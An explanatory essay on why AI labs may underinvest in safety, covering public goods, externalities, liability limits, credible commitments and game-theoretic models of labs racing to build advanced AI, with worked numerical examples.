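# Why companies may underprovide AI safety, and whether their promises to make their own AI safe are credible

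## What it means to call AI safety a public good

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Much of that work happens inside the companies that build the systems. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose the safeguards and decide when to release the models. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions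 had started to turn parts of it into law.

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that companies will make AI safe enough on their own. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. If it counts only its own gains, it will invest too little in safety. A lab can promise to do more than its own gains would justify, but that helps only if it keeps the promise when doing so becomes expensive.

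### Public goods and externalities

A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good because each catch leaves fewer for others, and satellite networks are not one because the operator can refuse to connect people who don't pay. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to provide it.

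An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are neither its seller nor its buyer. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou developed the idea about a century ago. The usual example is factory smoke, which drifts over the neighbours' homes, while the harm it does them never appears in the factory's accounts. An opinion piece in The National (September 2026) applied Pigou's idea to AI labs but noted that the comparison is imperfect, because neighbours could see the smoke and where it came from, whereas the engineers who build frontier models cannot always predict what their product will do.

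The phrase "AI safety" covers at least three things, and the economics differs for each.

One is reliability. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its customers does not want it inventing account terms, and will pay more for a model that gets them right. The lab collects that money, so reliability is mostly a private good, and the market supplies it much as it supplies good brakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contains a formal model of this, in which business customers bear the costs of unsafe models and so pay for safer ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws the boundary in a useful place. For accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, market forces back up the law. For catastrophes that hurt other people, they give too little discipline. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article argues for more insurance.)

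Safety knowledge is a public good in the textbook sense, at least after publication. Once a lab publishes a method for catching a model in a lie, any other lab can copy it without limiting the inventor's own use. A lab can still exclude others by keeping a result secret. The position paper *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) traces the point to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that private parties invest less in ideas than society would like because others can copy them. Trout finds the same problem in frontier AI, where safety research has high upfront costs and its results spill over to rivals.

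The remaining meaning of safety is lower risk to outsiders. Harm to people who are not customers of the company whose product caused it is an externality, which economists and lawyers also call third-party harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make fake sexual images of someone without that person's consent, even though the victim may never have used the product. Protecting one such victim is not a public good, because the protection goes to a particular person. But when the risk is to everybody, as with an engineered pandemic, reducing it also has both properties of a public good.

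Commentators often confuse public goods with externalities. Marta Khomyn, writing in October 2026 about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, called AI safety a public good because each lab bears only a fraction of the cost of getting it wrong, but that describes an externality. Khomyn also wrote that without government standards, companies' investments in safety will bring negative returns. That may be true of investments that protect strangers, but it is not true of investments in making the bank's chatbot safe.

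### How much safety is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer for public goods in a 1954 paper, putting into mathematics a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had been building for some 75 years. With an ordinary good, each buyer can choose a different quantity. With a public good everyone gets the same quantity, so the benefits of one more unit add up across people. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the resulting rule: the sum of what everyone would give up for one more unit should equal the cost of producing it. In money terms, if G is the amount of the good, bᵢ(G) its value to person i and c(G) its total cost, the efficient amount satisfies

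b₁′(G) + b₂′(G) + … + bₙ′(G) = c′(G)

where the prime mark means "for one more unit". This is the Samuelson condition. A firm that looks only to its own profit keeps a single term from the left-hand side, its own, and stops where b′(firm) = c′(G). As long as extra units bring less and less benefit and do not get cheaper to produce, it stops at a smaller G.

Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI lab $100 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The measure is worth one percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, to society, which is five times its cost. But suppose the lab would pay only $5 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, while other people bear the remaining $45 billion. The measure is then worth only one percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, to the lab, so the lab declines to spend $100 million on it, even if nobody there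 is reckless.

The lab would change its mind if it expected to bear $10 billion or more of the damage. It would also buy a measure with the same effect for $40 million. The argument is therefore consistent with labs spending a great deal on safety, and a large safety budget does not refute it. The argument predicts that labs will skip measures that cost more than they save the company but less than they save everyone in total, which in this example means measures costing between $50 million and $500 million.

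Free-riding adds a separate problem. Suppose the measure is research that costs $100 million and would save each of five labs $50 million. Together the labs would save $250 million, so the research is worth funding even without counting the benefits to outsiders. But no lab will fund it alone, because the cost exceeds its own savings. The five could split the cost at $20 million each, but any one of them would do better by paying nothing, provided the other four went ahead at $25 million each.

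This arithmetic depends on the assumed one percentage point, and nobody knows the true figure. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A lab and its critics can therefore use the same formula and get answers that differ by a factor of ten.

### Customers, reputation, courts and regulators

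Several forces could make the lab take more of the $50 billion into account. Customers are the most immediate, but they punish the failures that hurt them and have little reason to pay to protect strangers. They also know less than developers, who know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and keep much of this to themselves.

Reputation also gives a company some reason to prevent harm to outsiders, because a scandal over such harm can drive customers away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, notes that over the long run, damage to trust may give a company stronger reasons for care than short-term competition suggests. But labs partly share a reputation. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping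 regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful lab therefore protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own, but it cannot protect itself from their carelessness. Trout treats this as a collective action problem and compares it to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that hurt the entire American nuclear industry.

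Liability law addresses the externality directly. If a court would make the lab pay all $50 billion, the lab would face the same costs and benefits as society and would buy the measure. But victims have to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that people often cannot trace an AI-related harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on the model, and the users.

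Even a victim with a perfect case may not be fully compensated, because a firm cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this limit affects behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. The limit can therefore lead firms both to take on too much risky activity and to carry it out with too little care.

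In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if one occurs. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm that is liable for any accident it causes, but has assets y smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It stops where one more dollar of care would reduce its own expected losses by one dollar. That same dollar would reduce society's expected losses by L/y dollars, which is ten dollars with the figures above if $5 billion is everything the lab has. Shavell shows that care rises with assets and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

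A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell finds that negligence gives the stronger incentive. Suppose the chance of an accident is 3 percent without the $100 million measure and 2 percent with it. Under strict liability, the measure still saves the lab only 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so the lab doesn't buy it. If a court would treat skipping the measure as negligence, buying it frees the lab from all liability. That saves 3 percent of $5 billion, or $150 million, so the lab buys it. This works only if the court knows what proper care is, which is hard to establish for a technology this new.

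A rich lab can pay for a bad accident but not for the worst ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the accident in the example, although it also had roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Insurance adds little. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* (October 2025), citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million. Anthropic conceded in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction and nobody holds the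 developer liable.

A regulator can require a safety measure directly instead of relying on incentives. Shavell cautions that such rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them, and that a firm that complies still has no reason to consider whether it should be in the risky business at all. Writing good rules is very hard in AI because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years.

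### The weakest contributor and the best one

The Samuelson condition specifies how much of a public good to provide, but not how separate contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that the total is the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people pursue the same prize and one success serves the whole community.

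Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse than usual for best-shot goods. Nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good, because one person's extra contribution doesn't make up for another's shortfall. If the n contributors are equal, raising the level of the good by one unit takes one unit from each of them. The total added benefit is n × b′ and the total added cost is n × c′, where b′ and c′ are the added benefit and cost to each person. The n cancels, so the level that is best for each person is also best for the group. With a best-shot good, everyone but the top contributor can free-ride, and the top contributor still weighs only a private share of the benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play these games in sequence, and free-riding followed the predicted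 order.

AI safety has elements of both best-shot and weakest-link goods. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good, since everyone could adopt it after one team found it. Preventing a dangerous release looks more like a weakest-link good, since unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a similar warning from Anthropic that other companies may not adopt comparable safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own measures cannot remove.

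A hypothetical example shows how much the total risk can depend on one careless lab. Suppose four labs each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.4 percent. Making the four careful labs perfectly safe would reduce it to 5 percent, while reducing the fifth lab's risk to 0.1 percent would bring it down to about 0.5 percent.

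Hirshleifer's reassuring result about weakest-link goods therefore does not apply well to AI safety. It depends on the contributors caring about the good to a similar degree, and a lab that thinks catastrophe is a fantasy will do little to prevent one. It also depends on the contributors being the whole community. The labs are a tiny part of the community at risk, so even if all five agreed on the level of safety that suits them, they would still ignore everyone else's losses.

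### Where the public-good label fits badly

Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is a public good, by which they mean the end result, safe and controllable AI, which protects everybody. Markets may underprovide it, they argue, because each company pays its own costs but can't capture the full benefits, and countries face the same temptation to wait for others to act. Safety measures also tend to spread, because AI researchers often post their papers and code openly.

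The inputs to AI safety fit the definition of a public good less well. Computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. A company can also keep a testing tool as a trade secret. Safety work often requires advanced AI and can help produce more of it, which the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better interpretability tools, which show how a model arrives at its outputs, help people oversee a system but may also help someone else build a stronger and riskier one. Shutdown mechanisms and incident-response plans can be developed without advancing capabilities, but alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) mostly cannot. Governments that see AI as a strategic contest will hesitate to share research that also advances capabilities. When safety research improves a lab's product, however, the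 lab has a selfish reason to fund it.

Calling AI safety a public good could also discourage companies and states from providing it. If people see safety as everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states able to provide it may feel less responsible for it. And if the public expects labs to give away their safety advances while bearing the cost, labs may invest less in them. Blomquist and colleagues raise both as risks to study, but give no data on how large they are.

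The worry about responsibility is the more serious of the two for judging companies. Whether safety is called a public good or an externality doesn't change the arithmetic in the $100 million example, but it greatly affects who should pay. Beneficiaries normally share the cost of a public good, often through taxes, while the usual view of pollution is that the polluter should pay. A lab that describes the safety of its own product as a public good may be making a fair point about others copying its research, or it may be asking others to pay for harm its product causes.

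### How little anyone has measured

Bengio and colleagues list four obstacles to managing AI risk: market failures, gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, and institutions that cannot coordinate or keep up. Their account of market failures matches public goods theory. Companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Many of the harms also fall on third parties, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

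The evidence that companies underprovide safety is mostly indirect. The 2025 edition acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the concern rested on economic principles and research in other fields. The 2026 edition adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. Measuring the shortfall would require knowing how much labs spend on safety and how much risk each dollar removes. Companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk. The theoretical argument for underprovision is strong, but nobody can tell from it whether labs do half of what they should or nine tenths.

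### What makes a promise credible

A lab can offer to close the gap itself by making a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires it to make. How credible the promise is depends on what the lab would lose by breaking it.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Cheap talk can be useful when both sides want the same thing, such as a common format for reporting incidents. It conveys very little when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as when a careful lab and a careless one both announce that safety comes first.

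A costly signal is an action that is easier for a careful lab to take than for a careless one. Letting outsiders test a model before release is a good candidate, because a lab with a safe model risks little, while a lab with a dangerous one risks exposure. A large donation to safety research is a poorer signal, since a rich but careless lab could donate just as much. Either signal would be evidence about the lab today, but would not commit it to staying careful later.

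A binding commitment does constrain the lab, because it changes what the lab will gain or lose later. The safety measure in the earlier example costs $100 million and saves the lab $50 million. If the lab has signed a contract under which it forfeits $60 million for skipping the measure, then skipping costs it $110 million, and it pays for the measure instead. Any forfeit above $50 million would have the same effect, provided that outsiders were certain to detect a breach. If they would catch it only half the time, the expected penalty from the $60 million forfeit is $30 million. Skipping then costs the lab $80 million on average, so it is better off breaking its word.

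Honest promises can also fail, because circumstances change after the lab makes them. Suppose the lab sincerely made a promise that it expected to cost $40 million to keep, and keeping it was in the lab's own interest. Two years later, keeping the promise means holding back a product while competitors sell theirs, at a cost of $400 million. That is far more than the $50 million benefit and the $60 million forfeit combined. A credible commitment is a promise that the company will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes costly, which sincerity at the time of the promise does not guarantee.

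Outsiders have so far had few ways to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments are limited, partly because standard audits are lacking, and they cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Laws are more binding than pledges, but governments can reverse them too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, for example, that President Trump repealed a 2023 order by President Biden that had required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government.

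The same work adds that parties who would all gain from cooperating may be unable to commit to it credibly. One response is a conditional commitment, a promise that holds only if rivals do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The condition makes such a promise much easier to keep, because the lab does not lose ground to competitors by keeping it. But a single company that refuses to take part can release all the others from their promises.

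## Models of labs racing each other

Whether a lab gains by keeping a promise often depends on what its rivals do. Economists analyse such situations with game theory. They list each player's choices, work out how each player would fare under every combination of choices, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

### A race between two labs

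Suppose two equally able labs are competing to build a valuable AI system, and each must choose whether to work carefully or fast. The winner gets 100 if no catastrophe occurs. If one does, both labs lose 50. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 5 percent of the time, and a fast winner 25 percent of the time. Labs that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80 percent of the time.

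If both labs are careful, each has a 47.5 percent chance of winning without a catastrophe, which is worth 47.5. The 5 percent risk of losing 50 subtracts 2.5, so each lab averages 45. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival wins safely 60 percent of the time (three quarters of 80 percent). The chance that either lab causes a catastrophe is then 21 percent, which lowers each lab's average payoff by 10.5, so the fast lab averages 49.5 and the careful one 8.5. If both go fast, each averages 25. The table gives one lab's average payoff for these figures, and for a catastrophe in which each lab loses 100 instead of 50.

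| This lab | Its rival | Payoff if a catastrophe costs each lab 50 | Payoff if it costs each lab 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 42.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 49.5 | 39 |
| Careful | Fast | 8.5 | −2 |
| Fast | Fast | 25 | 12.5 |

With a loss of 50, a lab does better by going fast whether or not its rival does. It gets 25 rather than 8.5 if the rival goes fast, and 49.5 rather than 45 if the rival doesn't. Both labs therefore go fast and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma and a simple case of a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals might. Exchanging promises doesn't help by itself, since each lab would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the other kept its own.

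If the loss is 100 instead, each lab does best by matching its rival. Care yields 42.5 against 39 for speed when the rival is careful, and speed yields 12.5 against −2 for care when the rival is fast. Both labs being careful and both being fast are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether the labs trust each other. A lab should be careful only if it is at least about 81 percent sure that its rival will be. If the loss rises to 200, 35 percent is enough, and above about 462 being careful is better whatever the rival does. Game theorists call the middle range, where both outcomes are equilibria, a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can catch only a rabbit alone.

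### The first model of an AI race

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

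Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting safety where the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = µ / (e × n)

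or full safety if the formula comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all such races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and 80 percent end in disaster. Halving the enmity makes the race between two teams perfectly safe, but with five teams the risk is still 60 percent.

When two teams with the same µ and e can see each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. The leader can then take only the safety precautions its lead allows, and the lead is often small. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualified this finding. Rivals may compete less intensely if they learn that they are far apart, but may neglect safety if they learn that they are close.

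Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams, which usually makes the race more dangerous, can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

### More firms and a prize not worth having

In the 2013 model, precautions slow a team down, but no team has a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), centers on how firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk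 of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

More firms make this race both faster and more dangerous. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If the firm speeds up by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent when it has one equal rival and by about 0.9 percent when it has nine, because rivals then account for most of the total speed. The reward for moving money from safety to speed therefore grows with the number of rivals. In the NBER model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom once somebody reaches AGI.

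In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

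The same thing happens in the two-lab example if a catastrophe costs each lab 200. When both go fast, each expects to lose 12.5. But a lab that quits while its rival keeps going fast expects to lose 50, because it still faces the 25 percent risk and has given up its chance at the prize. So each lab stays in the race, even though it would prefer that neither had started.

In the NBER model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on how many firms there are. Below the same critical number, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm has room to spend on safety as well, but above it they make doom more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers, or a cautious public project that enters the race, can sometimes improve welfare.

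They also found that a firm can benefit from credibly promising to slow down, because its rivals then slow down too and the race becomes safer. The two-lab example only partly supports this. When each lab would lose 50 in a catastrophe, a lab that commits to being careful gets 8.5 instead of 25, because its rival goes fast anyway. When each would lose 100, the same commitment raises the lab's payoff from 12.5 to 42.5, because the rival then does best by being careful too.

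Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled when one lab's decision to slow down would lead its rivals to slow down too. Each lab in the model has a stake that it keeps if no catastrophe occurs, plus a chance at a commercial prize that goes to one lab. If all labs start at the same speed and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs any prize is large enough, but with three it must be worth more than three times the stake, and with five more than fifteen times. Unilateral restraint therefore looks much less promising in an industry of five labs than in an industry of two. Even when rivals do slow down, Gan found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all the labs.

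The NBER model is also relevant to interpreting AI companies' calls for industry-wide rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a firm may call for such rules out of self-interest, because limits that apply to every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a call is therefore weak evidence that the firm would be careful without the rules.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

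A lab also has to decide when to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models this decision for two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it privately and release it later. Tests catch an unsafe product only some of the time. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm whose product does harm pays damages and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival joins.

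In the simplest case, tests catch every unsafe product. Suppose the whole market is worth 100 per period to whoever serves it with a safe product, an unsafe product costs 900 in damages, and each product has an 11 percent chance of being unsafe. Releasing an untested product then loses 10 on average (89 − 99), and the firms would do best together if both waited for the test results. But suppose the first firm to release would keep 65 percent of the market, and the products are similar enough that both are safe 84 percent of the time. Going first then adds 15 to later earnings whenever both are safe, or 12.6 on average. This gain is larger than the loss of 10, so both firms release untested products at the same time, and neither gets a head start.

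If the first firm would keep only 60 percent, the head start is worth 8.4, too little to justify going first alone. But a firm that joins a rival's early release shares the market and the damages with it, so joining costs only 5. There are now two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which each releases early only because the other does. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 55 percent the head start is worth only 4.2, so both firms wait.

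This race is more likely when the products are more similar. Similarity raises the chance that both products are safe, and a head start is only worth having if there will be a rival.

Competition can also delay a release. If tests are poor and the products are alike, a firm learns most about whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each firm would rather let the other go first. Sometimes neither releases, even though doing so would raise their combined profits. In the model, firms release too early when the probability that a product is unsafe is low, and too late when it is higher. When it is higher still, the danger is so great that everyone waits anyway.

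"Too late" here means too late for the firms' joint profit. An early release tests the product on the public, which is useful to the firms only if they can withdraw the product before it does more harm. If they can't, as with a model that anyone can download and keep, what they learn doesn't reduce their losses.

Choi and colleagues also derived a liability rule, in which a firm should pay the same fraction of the harm as it collects of the benefit. If a safe product earns the firm 100 and gives its customers another 200 in value, the firm should be liable for a third of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but collect only a third of the benefit. The rule corrects the incentives of the two firms taken together, but each still wants to be first, so the race remains until the advantage of being first shrinks.

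### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

One might expect that a bad enough catastrophe would frighten everybody into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the catastrophe hits all players equally. Tan's two players are meant chiefly as countries, though the argument applies to firms too. One of them deploys AGI first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. On average they get

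leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it isn't, I the leader's cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the prize. The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. The player deploys once V passes I / ((1 − 2S)π), and D appears nowhere in that formula.

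With I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0, a player deploys as soon as AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment doesn't break even until AGI is worth 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 400 raises the break-even point to 112.5, but the player still deploys at 12.5, so the region grows.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on what the player is comparing. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys immediately and with the same chance of disaster. A player can ignore a disaster that is equally likely whichever side deploys, but not if it believes that nobody else will deploy for now. In the two-lab example, one lab's decision to go fast raises the risk from 5 to 21 percent, so a larger loss can restrain that lab. Tan defends the assumption about the rival by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should expect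 its opponent to accelerate by default.

Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. Their gain from leading increases by D × (own π − rival's π), the "saviour premium". If a lab puts its own chance of building a safe system at 85 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, the premium is 10 percent of 200, or 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the lab would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. In this case, a bigger potential disaster makes the lab hurry more. Two labs can each believe they are safer than the other, though at least one of them is wrong.

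The model offers two remedies. The leader could post a bond and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The bond would have to be twice D to raise the trigger to the level that is best for both players together, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much when D is the cost of global ruin. Alternatively, the players could agree to share the prize. With the figures above, the loser would need to be guaranteed 44 percent of it.

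### Do races need a fixed pool of resources or a single winner?

The NBER result about extra firms assumes the industry's resources are fixed, so a new firm takes its chips and staff from the others, but real entrants often bring new money. Gan's model instead gives each lab its own computing power and follows the industry through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the shared pace that would be best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

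Those figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The differences between cases are therefore more informative than the risk levels themselves. The risk is 53 percent when two labs race and 81 percent when four or five do, assuming that extra labs don't add danger by themselves. If each lab does add its own danger, labs may slow down as more of them join, but total risk still rose with the number of labs in every case Gan computed, from one lab to five.

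Gan's model also gives reason to doubt that speed and safety are simply two ends of one budget. When Gan made every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs took the difference from their customers and raised their spending on research as well, from 50 to 75 percent. The risk fell to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs had also coordinated their pace. (Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' goal, which exaggerates how readily they would do this. Models of AI suppliers and their business customers start from the opposite end, with buyers who pay for safety.)

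A single winner isn't essential either. In Gan's baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize only 55 percent of the time. If arriving early counts for half as much, the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent, and if it counts for nothing, to 12 percent. That is still 6 points above the coordinated level because of an externality: each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan warns that this doesn't prove the prize explains nearly everything, because the split depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the externality first leaves the risk at 33 percent. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap between the baseline and coordinated risk.

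The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. They still race when the risk is low. This setup seems closer to the present market, in which several labs sell competing models and the leader changes.

### Who suffers, and who knows the risk

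In all of these models except the Toulouse one, a catastrophe hurts the careful lab as much as the reckless one. This weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careful lab still suffers for its rival's mistakes. If only the lab that caused the catastrophe bore the loss in the two-lab example, care would be the best choice against any rival once the loss passed about 161, instead of 462. Many actual AI harms are closer to this version, since a chatbot that injures someone does not usually destroy its maker's competitors. For such harms, a court can restrain a lab with a far smaller penalty, if it can establish who was responsible.

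The payoffs so far also cover only the labs. Suppose outsiders would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe. Even if both labs are careful, the 5 percent risk means outsiders lose 250 on average, while the labs together gain 90. Unless the system also brings outsiders benefits worth more than 250, they would be better off if neither lab built it. Gan's coordinated pace also leaves out outsiders' losses, because it maximises only the labs' joint payoff.

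The model also assumes that every lab knows the odds of a catastrophe. In the version where each lab loses 100 in a catastrophe, two labs that trust each other can both be careful. But if one lab believes that a fast winner causes a catastrophe only 10 percent of the time, it expects to get 63 by going fast against a careful rival and 42.5 by being careful, so it goes fast. Its more worried rival expects this and goes fast too, because it would get 12.5 that way and −2 by being careful. One optimistic lab is therefore enough to start a race, and present evidence cannot prove its estimate wrong.

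### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue for racing often say, in effect, that if their side stops, the others will carry on, so their side may as well win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view as a payoff table in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and then rejects it. It argues that supporters of the view overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

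A philosophy teacher's blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, states the objection as a formula. If neither side builds superintelligent AI, both get zero. If one side builds it, that side gets W if the AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. If both build, each has an even chance of building it first. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability that the AI is unsafe. When p is greater than W / (W + D), this value is negative, so neither side wants to build unless the other does, and the game is a stag hunt.

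The switch comes at a 10 percent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold. The post points out that several heads of labs have publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more, or at least above zero, so by their own estimates an agreement to hold back could be stable. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, which is consistent with a stag hunt.

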